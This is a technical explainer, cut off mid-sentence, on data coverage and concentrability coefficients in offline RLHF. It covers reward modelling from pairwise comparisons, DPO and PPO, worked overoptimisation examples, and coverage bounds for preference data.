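# Data coverage (concentrability) in offline RLHF, and why real preference datasets rarely provide it

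## Learning from a fixed set of human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of written responses. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of response people pick. In offline RLHF, annotators finish all their comparisons before that training starts, and no new ones are added. How well this works depends on data coverage, which is whether the compared responses include enough of what the trained model will write. Theorists measure coverage with the concentrability coefficient, which grows as coverage gets worse. Proofs that offline RLHF finds a good model require this coefficient to be small in some sense. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, call the strictest version of that condition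 extremely hard to satisfy in practice because there are exponentially many possible responses.

### Prompts, responses and policies

A prompt $x$ is the text a language model receives, and a response $y$ is the text it writes back. For each prompt, the model assigns every possible response a probability, $\pi(y \mid x)$. In reinforcement learning, a rule of this kind is called a policy, and RLHF papers use that word for the language model itself.

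The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before preference training, usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example responses. The data distribution, $\mu$, is the source of the responses that annotators compared. Much of the theory treats the two as the same distribution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) make that assumption when they set up their method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, but neither of the human-preference datasets in their experiments fits it. The Reddit summaries that annotators compared came from a different, similarly trained SFT model. The 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic ended in responses from a large model whose identity they didn't know. For these dialogues, they had to build a stand-in reference policy by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the responses annotators had preferred.

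Theory mostly treats a language model's whole response as a single action, although the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and each token could be treated as a separate decision. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) justifies this by noting that the state is just the text so far and nothing random happens between tokens. The annotator's judgement also arrives only once the response is complete. The problem is therefore a contextual bandit, a simple reinforcement learning setting in which the policy receives a prompt, takes one action and gets a reward, which ends the episode.

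This simplification makes the set of actions enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{470}$ different responses of 100 tokens. By comparison, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early and influential RLHF system, on 33,000 prompts. Labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, or at most about 300,000 responses in total.

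### From comparisons to a reward model

To turn choices into a training signal, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden true reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that people choose between two responses with probabilities set by the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

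Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the annotator prefers $y_1$. If the two rewards are equal, each response is preferred 50% of the time. The higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 95% when it is 3. The model rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also assumes that everyone shares one reward, so it treats disagreement between annotators as noise. Such disagreement is common, and InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

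The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change any choice probability, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward.

A reward model $r_\phi$ is an estimate of $r^*$. Developers usually build it from the SFT model, swapping the layer that predicts the next token for one that outputs a single number. They then fit it by maximum likelihood: they look for the parameters $\phi$ that make the recorded choices most probable. With $y_w$ for the winning response, $y_l$ for the losing one and $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset, that means minimising

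$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Fitting a reward model to human comparisons is ordinary classification. The loss is an average over the data, so a large error on a response that hardly ever appears adds almost nothing to it. Song and colleagues state formally that, at best, the learned reward model has small squared error on average over the data distribution, after allowing for an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

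### The objective, and the price of moving away

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step would be to find the policy with the highest average score. In practice developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

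KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is an average over responses sampled from the trained policy. Each response contributes the natural logarithm of how many times likelier it is under the trained policy than under the reference policy, so one that training has made ten times likelier contributes about 2.3. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and infinite if the trained policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference policy.

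The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy, and its value varies a lot. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes runs with $\beta = 0.05$. Anthropic researchers used 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and suspected that they could have dropped the penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is there to preserve variety in the model's output and to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. But the penalty holds the policy close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, while the reward model is accurate on responses from $\mu$. If the two distributions differ, staying near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ doesn't guarantee staying near $\mu$.

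### Two routes from the same data

The older route optimises this objective by reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the penalty, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score from an unfinished response. PPO makes tokens more likely if they led to better results than expected and less likely if they led to worse ones, while keeping each update small. The updated policy then generates new responses. The prompts need no human labels; OpenAI used 31,000 unlabelled prompts for InstructGPT.

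All this requires several large models in memory and a great deal of text generation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids both the separate reward model and the sampling. It starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and rescales, with $Z(x)$ as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Write $h_\pi(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the log-ratio of a policy to the reference policy, scaled by $\beta$. Solving for $r$, and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry likelihood, gives the DPO loss:

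$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x)$$

$$r(x,y) = h_{\pi_r}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h_\pi(x,y_w) - h_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The third line follows from the second because $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels in the difference. This avoids computing $Z(x)$, which would require summing over every possible response. The result is the reward-model loss with $h_\pi$ in place of the reward, so the policy also serves as its own reward model. Each training step raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one, and the steps are larger for pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order.

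In theory, the two routes lead to the same policy if the reward models and policies considered match and the optimisation is exact. But they use the data differently, which matters a good deal when coverage is incomplete. DPO never generates responses during training, so its loss compares only responses in the dataset, and the probabilities of all other responses change only as a side effect.

### What "online" means

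Researchers define "online" and "offline" differently, which causes a lot of confusion. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that the field has no agreed definition. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls a method online if it trains on responses from the current policy, even when the model that judges those responses learned from the same fixed dataset that the offline method trains on. Song and colleagues use the word the same way. Xiong and colleagues reserve "online" for training during which people supply new judgements, so they class PPO with a fixed reward model as offline.

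There are three arrangements behind the two words:

| Arrangement | Source of the responses | Source of the judgements | New preference information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static data, as in standard DPO | Fixed dataset | Original annotators | No |
| Frozen reward model, as in standard PPO | Current policy | Reward model fitted to the fixed dataset | No |
| Fresh labels | Current policy | Annotators, in every round | Yes |

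On-policy data are responses sampled from the current version of the model being trained. The last two arrangements both use them. But a frozen reward model was trained on the original comparisons, so its scores for new responses add no evidence about what people prefer. New responses can still help. Xiong and colleagues cite results in which DPO does better on newly sampled responses labelled by a reward model than on the static dataset, and they suggest that reward models may generalise better than policies do. Sampling also allows a direct estimate of the KL penalty, which is an average over the trained policy's own responses.

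By contrast, the fresh-label loop described in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) samples two responses from the current policy, asks for a preference between them, adds the answer to the dataset, refits the reward model, updates the policy, and repeats. According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic and Meta both ran such loops roughly weekly, and Meta's Llama 2 project added about 1.4 million new comparisons to the 1.5 million open-source ones it began with. Most developers can't afford that. Another AI model can replace the annotators. Its answers add new information if it didn't learn from the same dataset, but that information is about the model's own preferences.

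Xiong and colleagues define offline RLHF as RLHF with no new preference labels after the dataset is complete. This includes both DPO on static data and PPO against a frozen reward model. It is the useful definition for coverage, because coverage depends on whether anyone judges the responses that the policy has moved towards.

### A small example of the problem

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Response A is good (true reward 1), while B and C are poor (true reward 0). The data distribution, here the same as the reference policy, produces A and B almost half the time each and C once in a thousand. Annotators judge 1,000 pairs. C appears in about two of them and happens to win both, which has about a one in seven chance under the Bradley-Terry model.

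Since C never loses, raising its fitted score always improves the likelihood, so the score rises until it reaches a imposed ceiling, say 5. If the fitted scores for A and B are exactly right, the reward model gives the correct choice probability for 998 of every 1,000 comparisons. Its mean squared error over the data distribution is only 0.025, so the model looks accurate when its errors are averaged over the data.

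The exact solution to the KL-regularised objective with $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies the reference probability of A by about 7, of B by 1, and of C by about 22,000.

| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Probability in the data | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 49.95% | 14% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 49.95% | 2% |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0.1% | 84% |

The average fitted reward climbs from 0.5 to 4.3, while the average true reward drops from 0.5 to 0.14. Researchers call this pattern overoptimisation, and it occurs here even though the KL penalty is on throughout. DPO has the same problem, because nothing in these 1,000 comparisons stops the log-ratio for C from rising. More sampling would not help if the reward model is frozen, because it would return 5 for C every time. A few dozen new human judgements of C would expose the error.

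Real reward models don't store a separate score for each response. A neural network's score for C would depend partly on what it had learned from similar responses, so the error might be smaller, or it might extend to other responses like C. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes how, at large scale, the policy drifts away from the responses that the human-labelled data cover and ends up where the reward model is inaccurate. In the example, the trained policy produces C about 840 times as often as the data distribution did. The basic concentrability coefficient is a ratio of this kind.

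## What a concentrability coefficient measures

The factor of 840 for response C is a concentrability coefficient in its simplest form, the largest ratio of the policy's probability to the data distribution's:

$$C_{\max}(\pi) = \max_{x,y}\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, define 0/0 as 0 and any positive number divided by 0 as infinity. A response that neither distribution produces therefore doesn't affect the coefficient, but one that only the policy produces makes it infinite.

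A single response settles the largest ratio, however rarely the policy writes it. The other basic form averages the ratio over the policy's own responses:

$$C_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\mu}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The two expressions are equal because averaging over $\pi$ is the same as averaging over $\mu$ with each response weighted by the ratio. Huang and colleagues use this form, with the reference policy as the data distribution, and relate it to the chi-squared divergence, which they define as

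$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\mu} - 1\right)^{2}\right]$$

The ratio averages 1 under $\mu$, so expanding the square gives $C_{\text{avg}} = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$. (Many authors leave out the factor of one half, and for them the coefficient is one plus the divergence.)

Both coefficients are at least 1, and they equal 1 when the two distributions match. The average ratio never exceeds the largest one, but it can be far smaller. For example, if a policy produces some response once in a million times, the data distribution produces it once in a trillion, and the two otherwise match, the largest ratio is a million and the average is about 2. In the A, B and C example the two are close, at 840 and 706, because the trained policy produces C most of the time. The KL divergence in that example is only 5.4 because it averages the logarithm of the ratio.

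### From error on the data to error under the policy

Fitting a reward model makes its squared error small on average over $\mu$. A developer who is about to optimise against that model needs to know something else, namely how far it misjudges the average reward of a policy $\pi$. Write $e(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$ for the error on one response. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big| = \left|\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,e\right]\right| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\right)^{2}\right]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[e^2\big]} = \sqrt{C_{\text{avg}}(\pi)\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[e^2\big]}$$

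The equality on the left changes the distribution from $\pi$ to $\mu$ by reweighting. The inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, which says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The error in a policy's value is therefore at most the square root of the coefficient times the root mean squared error on the data, which is why theorists care about the coefficient.

The same bound holds with $C_{\max}$, since $C_{\max}$ is at least as large as $C_{\text{avg}}$. Jiang and Xie derive it differently, from $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e^2] \le C_{\max}(\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]$. This inequality is stronger in one respect, because it limits the typical size of the errors on the policy's responses, whereas the bound with $C_{\text{avg}}$ limits only their average, in which overestimates and underestimates can cancel. Both versions assume that the learned and true rewards share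 a scale. Comparisons determine rewards only up to an unknown constant for each prompt, so preference data require a version stated in terms of pairs of responses.

An example with two responses shows how the bound behaves. The data distribution gives the first response probability 0.001, and the policy gives it 0.5. The second response gets the remaining probability under each distribution. The learned reward is 1 too high for the first response and correct for the second.

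| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on the data | 0.001 × 1² | 0.001 |
| Average ratio | 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 0.5005 | about 250 |
| Bound on the value error | √(250 × 0.001) | 0.50 |
| Actual value error | 0.5 × 1 | 0.50 |

The bound is almost exact. With the largest ratio, 500, it would be 0.71. The bound is also close in the A, B and C example, where a coefficient of 706 and a mean squared error of 0.025 give a bound of 4.2, the same amount by which the learned reward overrated the trained policy.

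Both examples put the error on the rare response, which is the worst place for it. Suppose instead that the first response is scored correctly and the second is off by about 0.03. The mean squared error is again 0.001 and the bound is again 0.5, but the policy's value is now off by less than 0.02. The coefficient depends only on the two distributions, so the bound must hold for the worst arrangement of errors with the same mean squared error. A large error is therefore possible when the coefficient is large, but not certain.

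The coefficient also affects how much data a guarantee requires. For well-behaved model classes, the mean squared error shrinks roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, so the bound on the value error shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{C/n}$. A policy with a coefficient of 250 therefore needs about 250 times as many examples as one with a coefficient of 1 for the same guarantee.

### Which policies the data must cover

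So far the policy has been given in advance. Training chooses one, and this makes the condition harder to meet. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average reward of a policy and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ its average under the learned reward. Leave out the KL penalty for simplicity, and suppose training finds the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $\hat{J}$. For any comparator policy $\pi^*$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat{J}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat{J}(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

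because $\hat{J}(\hat\pi)$ is at least $\hat{J}(\pi^*)$. The trained policy can fall short because the learned reward underrates the comparator or because it overrates the trained policy. Controlling the underrating takes a small coefficient for $\pi^*$. Controlling the overrating takes a small coefficient for $\hat\pi$, and nobody knows $\hat\pi$ before training. Worse, training selects policies for high learned reward, and so it favours the ones whose reward is overestimated.

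A guarantee that holds before training therefore has to account for any policy the learner might output. The corresponding condition is all-policy coverage (some papers call it global coverage), which means that the largest coefficient over the whole policy class is small. Single-policy coverage requires a small coefficient only at the comparator. This is enough if the algorithm has some other protection against overrating the policy it outputs. Pessimistic algorithms get that protection by scoring a policy low when the data leave its reward uncertain.

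The gap between the two conditions can be large even in small problems. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives an example with two actions, where most of the data contain the good one. Say the good action makes up 99% of the data. A policy that always takes it has a coefficient of about 1.01, while a policy that always takes the bad action has a coefficient of 100. A guarantee based on all-policy coverage depends on the larger coefficient, even though nobody wants the policy that produces it.

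The all-policy coefficient grows with the number of possible responses. If there are $K$ possible responses, and the class includes, for each of them, a policy that always writes it, the coefficient is at least $K$ for any data distribution, since some response must have probability $1/K$ or less. For the 100-token responses counted earlier, this lower bound is about $10^{470}$. In the same problem, the single-policy coefficient is 2 if the best response has probability $1/2$ under the data distribution.

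Restricting the policy class makes all-policy coverage easier to achieve. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster et al., 2022) defines coverability as the smallest all-policy coefficient that any data distribution could achieve for a given class. For a class of two policies it is at most 2, because an equal mixture of the two gives each output at least half the probability that either policy gives it. All-policy coverage is infeasible for unrestricted policies over text, but for a realistic class the difficulty depends on how much the policies differ.

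Single-policy coverage gives a weaker guarantee. The comparator need not be the best policy, and the guarantee weakens as the comparator's coefficient grows. Huang and colleagues describe the result as competing with the best policy that the data cover well. If the data came from the reference policy, that policy has a coefficient of 1, so the trained model should never end up much worse than the reference policy it started from. There is no guarantee of finding an excellent response that is missing from the data.

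### From simulators to fixed datasets

Reinforcement learning theorists needed such a ratio long before RLHF. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) studies an algorithm that estimates the future reward from each state and repeatedly refits the estimate at states sampled from a distribution $\mu$. Each refit has a small average error over $\mu$, but the errors carry over between rounds, and the policies involved may lead to states where the errors are large.

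An earlier condition, which they credit to Munos in 2003, compared $\mu$ with the distribution of the next state after any single action. In the continuous state spaces they studied, that condition excluded deterministic systems. They offered a looser condition based on the ratio of the state distribution $m$ steps ahead to $\mu$. It takes the largest ratio over all sequences of $m$ policies, then averages over $m$ with less weight on the distant future. They called this largest ratio the $m$-step concentrability of the future-state distribution, which gave the coefficient its name. They assumed a simulator that could produce a transition from any state, so they could choose $\mu$, unlike in the offline setting.

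In offline learning, the dataset determines $\mu$. Xie and colleagues cite Chen and Jiang's (2019) work on this setting, *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, for the conditions under which fitted Q-iteration, a standard offline algorithm, succeeds. The ratio must have a finite upper bound over all admissible policies, so the data must cover all of them, and the functions the algorithm fits must be rich enough to represent every intermediate target. Under these conditions, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the coefficient and doesn't depend on the number of states, which is a real advantage when the state space is huge.

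*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) requires much less coverage. It defines $C^*$ as the largest ratio for an optimal policy alone. If states are prompts, actions are responses, and the optimal policy always writes $y^*(x)$, then $C^*$ is the maximum over prompts $x$ of the probability of $x$ in use divided by the probability of the pair $(x, y^*(x))$ in the data. It therefore also reflects mismatches between the prompts in the dataset and the prompts the model will receive. If an expert who always acts optimally produced all the data, $C^*$ is 1.

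A small $C^*$ does not by itself guarantee a small loss, because the loss also depends on how the action is chosen. For any sample size of 500 or more, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a problem in which at least 90% of the data show the best action, yet picking the action with the highest average reward in the data gives an expected loss of almost 0.3, with rewards between 0 and 1. A poor action that rarely appears in the data can look best by chance, as C did. They then subtract from each average a penalty that is larger for actions with fewer observations. With one context and $N$ observations, this reduces the expected loss to the order of $\sqrt{C^*/N}$.

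They also prove lower bounds, which apply to every possible algorithm. With a single context and $C^*$ of at least 2, no algorithm can guarantee a loss of smaller order than $\sqrt{C^*/N}$. Below 2 the problem changes character, because the best action then makes up more than half the data and a learner can simply copy the most frequent one. With $S \ge 2$ contexts, the penalised rule and the lower bound agree, up to logarithmic factors, on a worst-case loss of order

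$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N}$$

With 1,000 prompts and 100,000 observed rewards, the loss is 0.01 when $C^* = 1$, 0.11 when $C^* = 2$, and about 1 when $C^* = 101$, ignoring constants and logarithms. A loss of 1 is the entire range of the reward.

These lower bounds show that for some problems with a given $C^*$, the dataset doesn't contain enough information to do better, so the dependence on coverage is not just a weakness of the proofs. However, they are worst-case results for a learner that sees rewards directly and treats each context separately. They may not apply to a reward model that generalizes from one prompt to another.

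### Size, noise, diversity and support

Coverage is distinct from dataset size, the property most easily mistaken for it. Drawing more responses from the same distribution helps only by reducing the mean squared error and does not change the coefficient, though drawing them from a different distribution can. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, reads most of the field's sample-size bounds as a coverage factor multiplied by a separate factor for the complexity of the problem or model class, but stresses that this is an interpretation, not a theorem.

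Label noise doesn't affect the coefficient either, because the ratio of policy to data probabilities doesn't depend on how often annotators agree. Noise makes the true reward harder to estimate. It also raises the loss on held-out comparisons even if the reward model is accurate, since no model can reliably predict which response an annotator will prefer when annotators are divided. But noise and poor coverage make each other worse, as C's two lucky wins showed.

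The coefficient depends on both the dataset and the policy, whereas diversity, in the everyday sense of many topics and styles, depends only on the data. If a dataset is spread evenly over 1,000 responses, it is as varied as those responses allow, but a policy that always produces the same one of them has a coefficient of 1,000. Expert data can be extremely narrow and still have a coefficient of 1 for the expert, although comparisons complicate this because an annotator who sees the same response twice has nothing to choose between. Broadening a dataset may therefore improve or worsen coverage, depending on whether the trained policy will produce the added responses.

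Coverage requires more than support, which only means that the data distribution gives nonzero probability to everything the policy might write. A language model sampled without truncation gives every response some probability, so it has full support, and the coefficient is finite when response length is limited. But it can still be too large to be useful. If a response has data probability $10^{-12}$ and the policy writes it half the time, the average ratio is $2.5 \times 10^{11}$, and a dataset of a million responses will almost certainly not include it. Jiang and Xie make the same point about importance sampling, which estimates a policy's value by reweighting recorded rewards with the ratio $\pi/\mu$. With full support, the estimate is correct on average, but its error on a finite dataset grows with the ratio.

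Without support, the coefficient is infinite, and Steier notes that consistent improvement is then impossible unless one makes a further assumption. The usual one is that reward depends on features that responses share. The data may then determine the reward of a response that no annotator saw.

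## What changes when the data are comparisons

The bounds in the previous section assume that fitting makes the reward model's error $e$ small on individual responses, but comparisons only provide information about differences between rewards. Song and colleagues rely on a standard result that the average of $(e(y_1)-e(y_2))^2$ over the compared pairs shrinks as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons and the prompt is omitted from the notation. The data therefore have to cover pairs of responses.

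### Why covering each response is not enough

Suppose a prompt has four responses, and annotators compare A with B half the time and C with D the other half. Each response makes up a quarter of the responses shown, so no policy has a ratio above 4, which is excellent coverage by the standards of the previous section.

If the true rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B, 3 for C and 2 for D, annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, and C to D equally often. Lowering the rewards of C and D by 4 each leaves both percentages the same but makes A the best response instead of C. A million more comparisons of these two pairs would not help to choose between A and C.

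Comparing B with C would fix this, because gaps add up: the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The estimation errors accumulate too, so a long chain of comparisons gives a weak estimate. (The same gap in knowledge exists between responses to different prompts, but it does no harm there, since a policy never has to choose between them.)

The problem goes away if the two responses are independent draws from the same distribution $\mu$. A then meets C as often as it meets B. The mean squared error on gaps also becomes exactly twice the variance of $e$ over $\mu$, so if it is small, $e$ must be nearly constant, and a constant error is harmless. Repeating the Cauchy-Schwarz argument gives

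$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{avg}}(\pi)-1}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\big[(e(y_1)-e(y_2))^2\big]}$$

so the ordinary coefficient is enough. Song and colleagues use independence in a similar way to compare two policies. If neither policy's ratio exceeds $C$, the ratio for a pair with one response from each is at most $C^2$.

Whether the compared responses are drawn independently depends on how the dataset was built. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) and *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) both allow any joint distribution over these responses. In some of their experiments, Rashidinejad and Tian generate ten responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model and keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Two good responses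 are then rarely compared with each other, which leaves little direct evidence about which is better.

Independence is also a property of the sampling process, and a finite dataset may contain only one pair of responses for a given prompt. The gap between any other pair of responses to that prompt then has to be inferred from other prompts.

### A coefficient for comparisons

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a concentrability coefficient that takes all this into account. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of reward functions the reward model can represent, and let $e_r = r - r^*$ be the error of a candidate $r$ from that set. For a comparator policy $\pi^*$ and a baseline distribution $\nu$, the coefficient for a single prompt is

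$$C_{\text{pref}}(\pi^*,\nu) = \max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[e_r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[(e_r(y_1)-e_r(y_2))^2\big]}}\right\}$$

The numerator is the amount by which the candidate underrates the comparator relative to the baseline. Overrating doesn't count, because the algorithm is pessimistic and handles it separately. The denominator is the candidate's typical error on the gaps between compared responses. The supremum selects the worst candidate, which fits the comparisons well but still badly underrates the comparator. The outer maximum only keeps the coefficient from going negative.

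The coefficient needs a baseline because comparisons don't determine the reward's additive constant. A candidate that is 10 too low on every response gets every gap right, so the denominator is zero, yet it underrates every policy by 10. Without the baseline, the coefficient would therefore be infinite for any policy and any dataset. With it, the comparator's error of 10 and the baseline's error of 10 cancel. In the four-response example, the errors don't fully cancel. If the comparator always writes C and the baseline is uniform, the candidate that lowers C and D by 4 underrates the comparator by 4 and the baseline by 2. This leaves an error of 2, but the candidate still gets every compared gap right, so the coefficient is infinite.

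If the comparator and the baseline are the same distribution, the numerator is zero for every candidate, and so is the coefficient. This doesn't mean that the data are good. Any policy is exactly zero better than itself, so there is nothing to estimate. It does have a practical use, though. Zhan and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; c\;C_{\text{pref}}(\pi^*,\nu)\;\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}}$$

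where $c$ is a constant, $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the reward class, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure and $\kappa$ depends on the range of rewards. Setting the comparator equal to the baseline makes the right-hand side zero, so the trained policy is at least as good as the baseline. They therefore recommend using the distribution of one of the two compared responses as the baseline. Rashidinejad and Tian, whose guarantee uses a similar coefficient, suggest the responses that annotators chose.

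If the two responses are drawn independently and the baseline is the distribution of the second, $C_{\text{pref}}$ is at most the square root of the largest ratio between the comparator and the distribution of the first. If that largest ratio is 100, for example, the coefficient is at most 10. The coefficient can reach this bound when $\mathcal{R}$ contains every possible function, but it can be much smaller for a more restricted class. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the coefficient.

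### Covering steps or whole responses

Zhan and colleagues state their results for trajectories, which are sequences of $H$ steps. At each step, a policy observes a state and takes an action. Offline reinforcement learning theory commonly uses a per-step coefficient, which compares how often the comparator and the data reach a given state and take a given action there. The per-trajectory coefficient compares the probabilities of entire trajectories, and it can be exponentially larger.

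Suppose that at each step the data contain the comparator's action with probability $1/C$, independently of the other steps. The per-step coefficient is $C$. The comparator's full sequence appears with probability $1/C^H$, so the per-trajectory coefficient is $C^H$. With $C=2$ and 100 steps, that is about $10^{30}$. (The proof that Zhan and colleagues print for this result uses a different construction, in which the comparator's sequence never appears and the per-trajectory coefficient is infinite.)

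Could an algorithm get by with good per-step coverage anyway? Their second theorem rules this out with an example in which only the last two actions matter. Each action is either $a$ or $b$, and the true rewards follow one of two cases:

| Last two actions | Reward in case 1 | Reward in case 2 | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $b$ | 1 | 1 | Yes, half the time |
| $b$, then $a$ | 1 | 1 | Yes, half the time |
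| $a$, then $a$ | 2 | 0 | Never |
| $b$, then $b$ | 0 | 2 | Never |

Each action appears half the time at each step, so the per-step coefficient is 2. But every comparison is between two sequences worth 1, so annotators are equally likely to choose either sequence in both cases, and their choices carry no information about which case holds. Any policy's losses in the two cases add up to 2, so it loses at least 1 in one of them, however many comparisons there are. With a separate reward recorded for each action, a single sequence would have been enough to identify the case. Zhan and colleagues believe this is the first proof that offline learning from whole-sequence preferences is harder than offline learning from step-by-step rewards.

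The example depends on the two actions being correlated in the data. If they were chosen independently, $a,a$ and $b,b$ would each appear a quarter of the time, and the annotators' comparisons would soon reveal the answer. So the theorem shows that per-step coverage alone cannot guarantee success, but learning can still succeed on many datasets with good per-step coverage.

Their third theorem gives a lower bound on the loss when the per-trajectory coefficient $C$ is finite. The bound comes from an example in which one sequence appears in the data with probability $1/C$, and its reward is either slightly above or slightly below that of the alternative. Only comparisons between the two are informative, and for large $C$ these make up about $2/C$ of the data. The number of comparisons needed to tell which reward is higher therefore grows in proportion to $C$. For large $N$, no algorithm can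 guarantee a loss of smaller order than $\sqrt{(C-1)/N}$, which nearly matches what their own algorithm achieves. Because $C$ is defined per trajectory, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with sequence length unless the reward has structure that the learner can use.

For language models, the two coefficients coincide, because the state is the whole text so far, and reaching the last state and taking the last action amounts to writing the entire response. The ratio of next-token probabilities is misleading for text because small differences multiply across tokens. If every token the comparator writes is 10% likelier under the comparator than under the data distribution, the ratio for a 100-token response is about 14,000.

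### Feature coverage

Zhu and colleagues make the assumption of shared features precise by taking the reward to be linear, $r(x,y)=\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle$, where $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features and $\theta$ holds their weights. For a language model, the features are usually the numbers that come out of the network once its last layer is removed. What matters then is how the features differ within each compared pair:

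$$\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\phi(y_1^i)-\phi(y_0^i)\big)\big(\phi(y_1^i)-\phi(y_0^i)\big)^{\top}$$

A direction in which compared responses often differ gets a large value in this matrix, and the fitted weights are accurate there. Write $v$ for the average difference in features between the comparator's responses and the baseline's. The linear coefficient is

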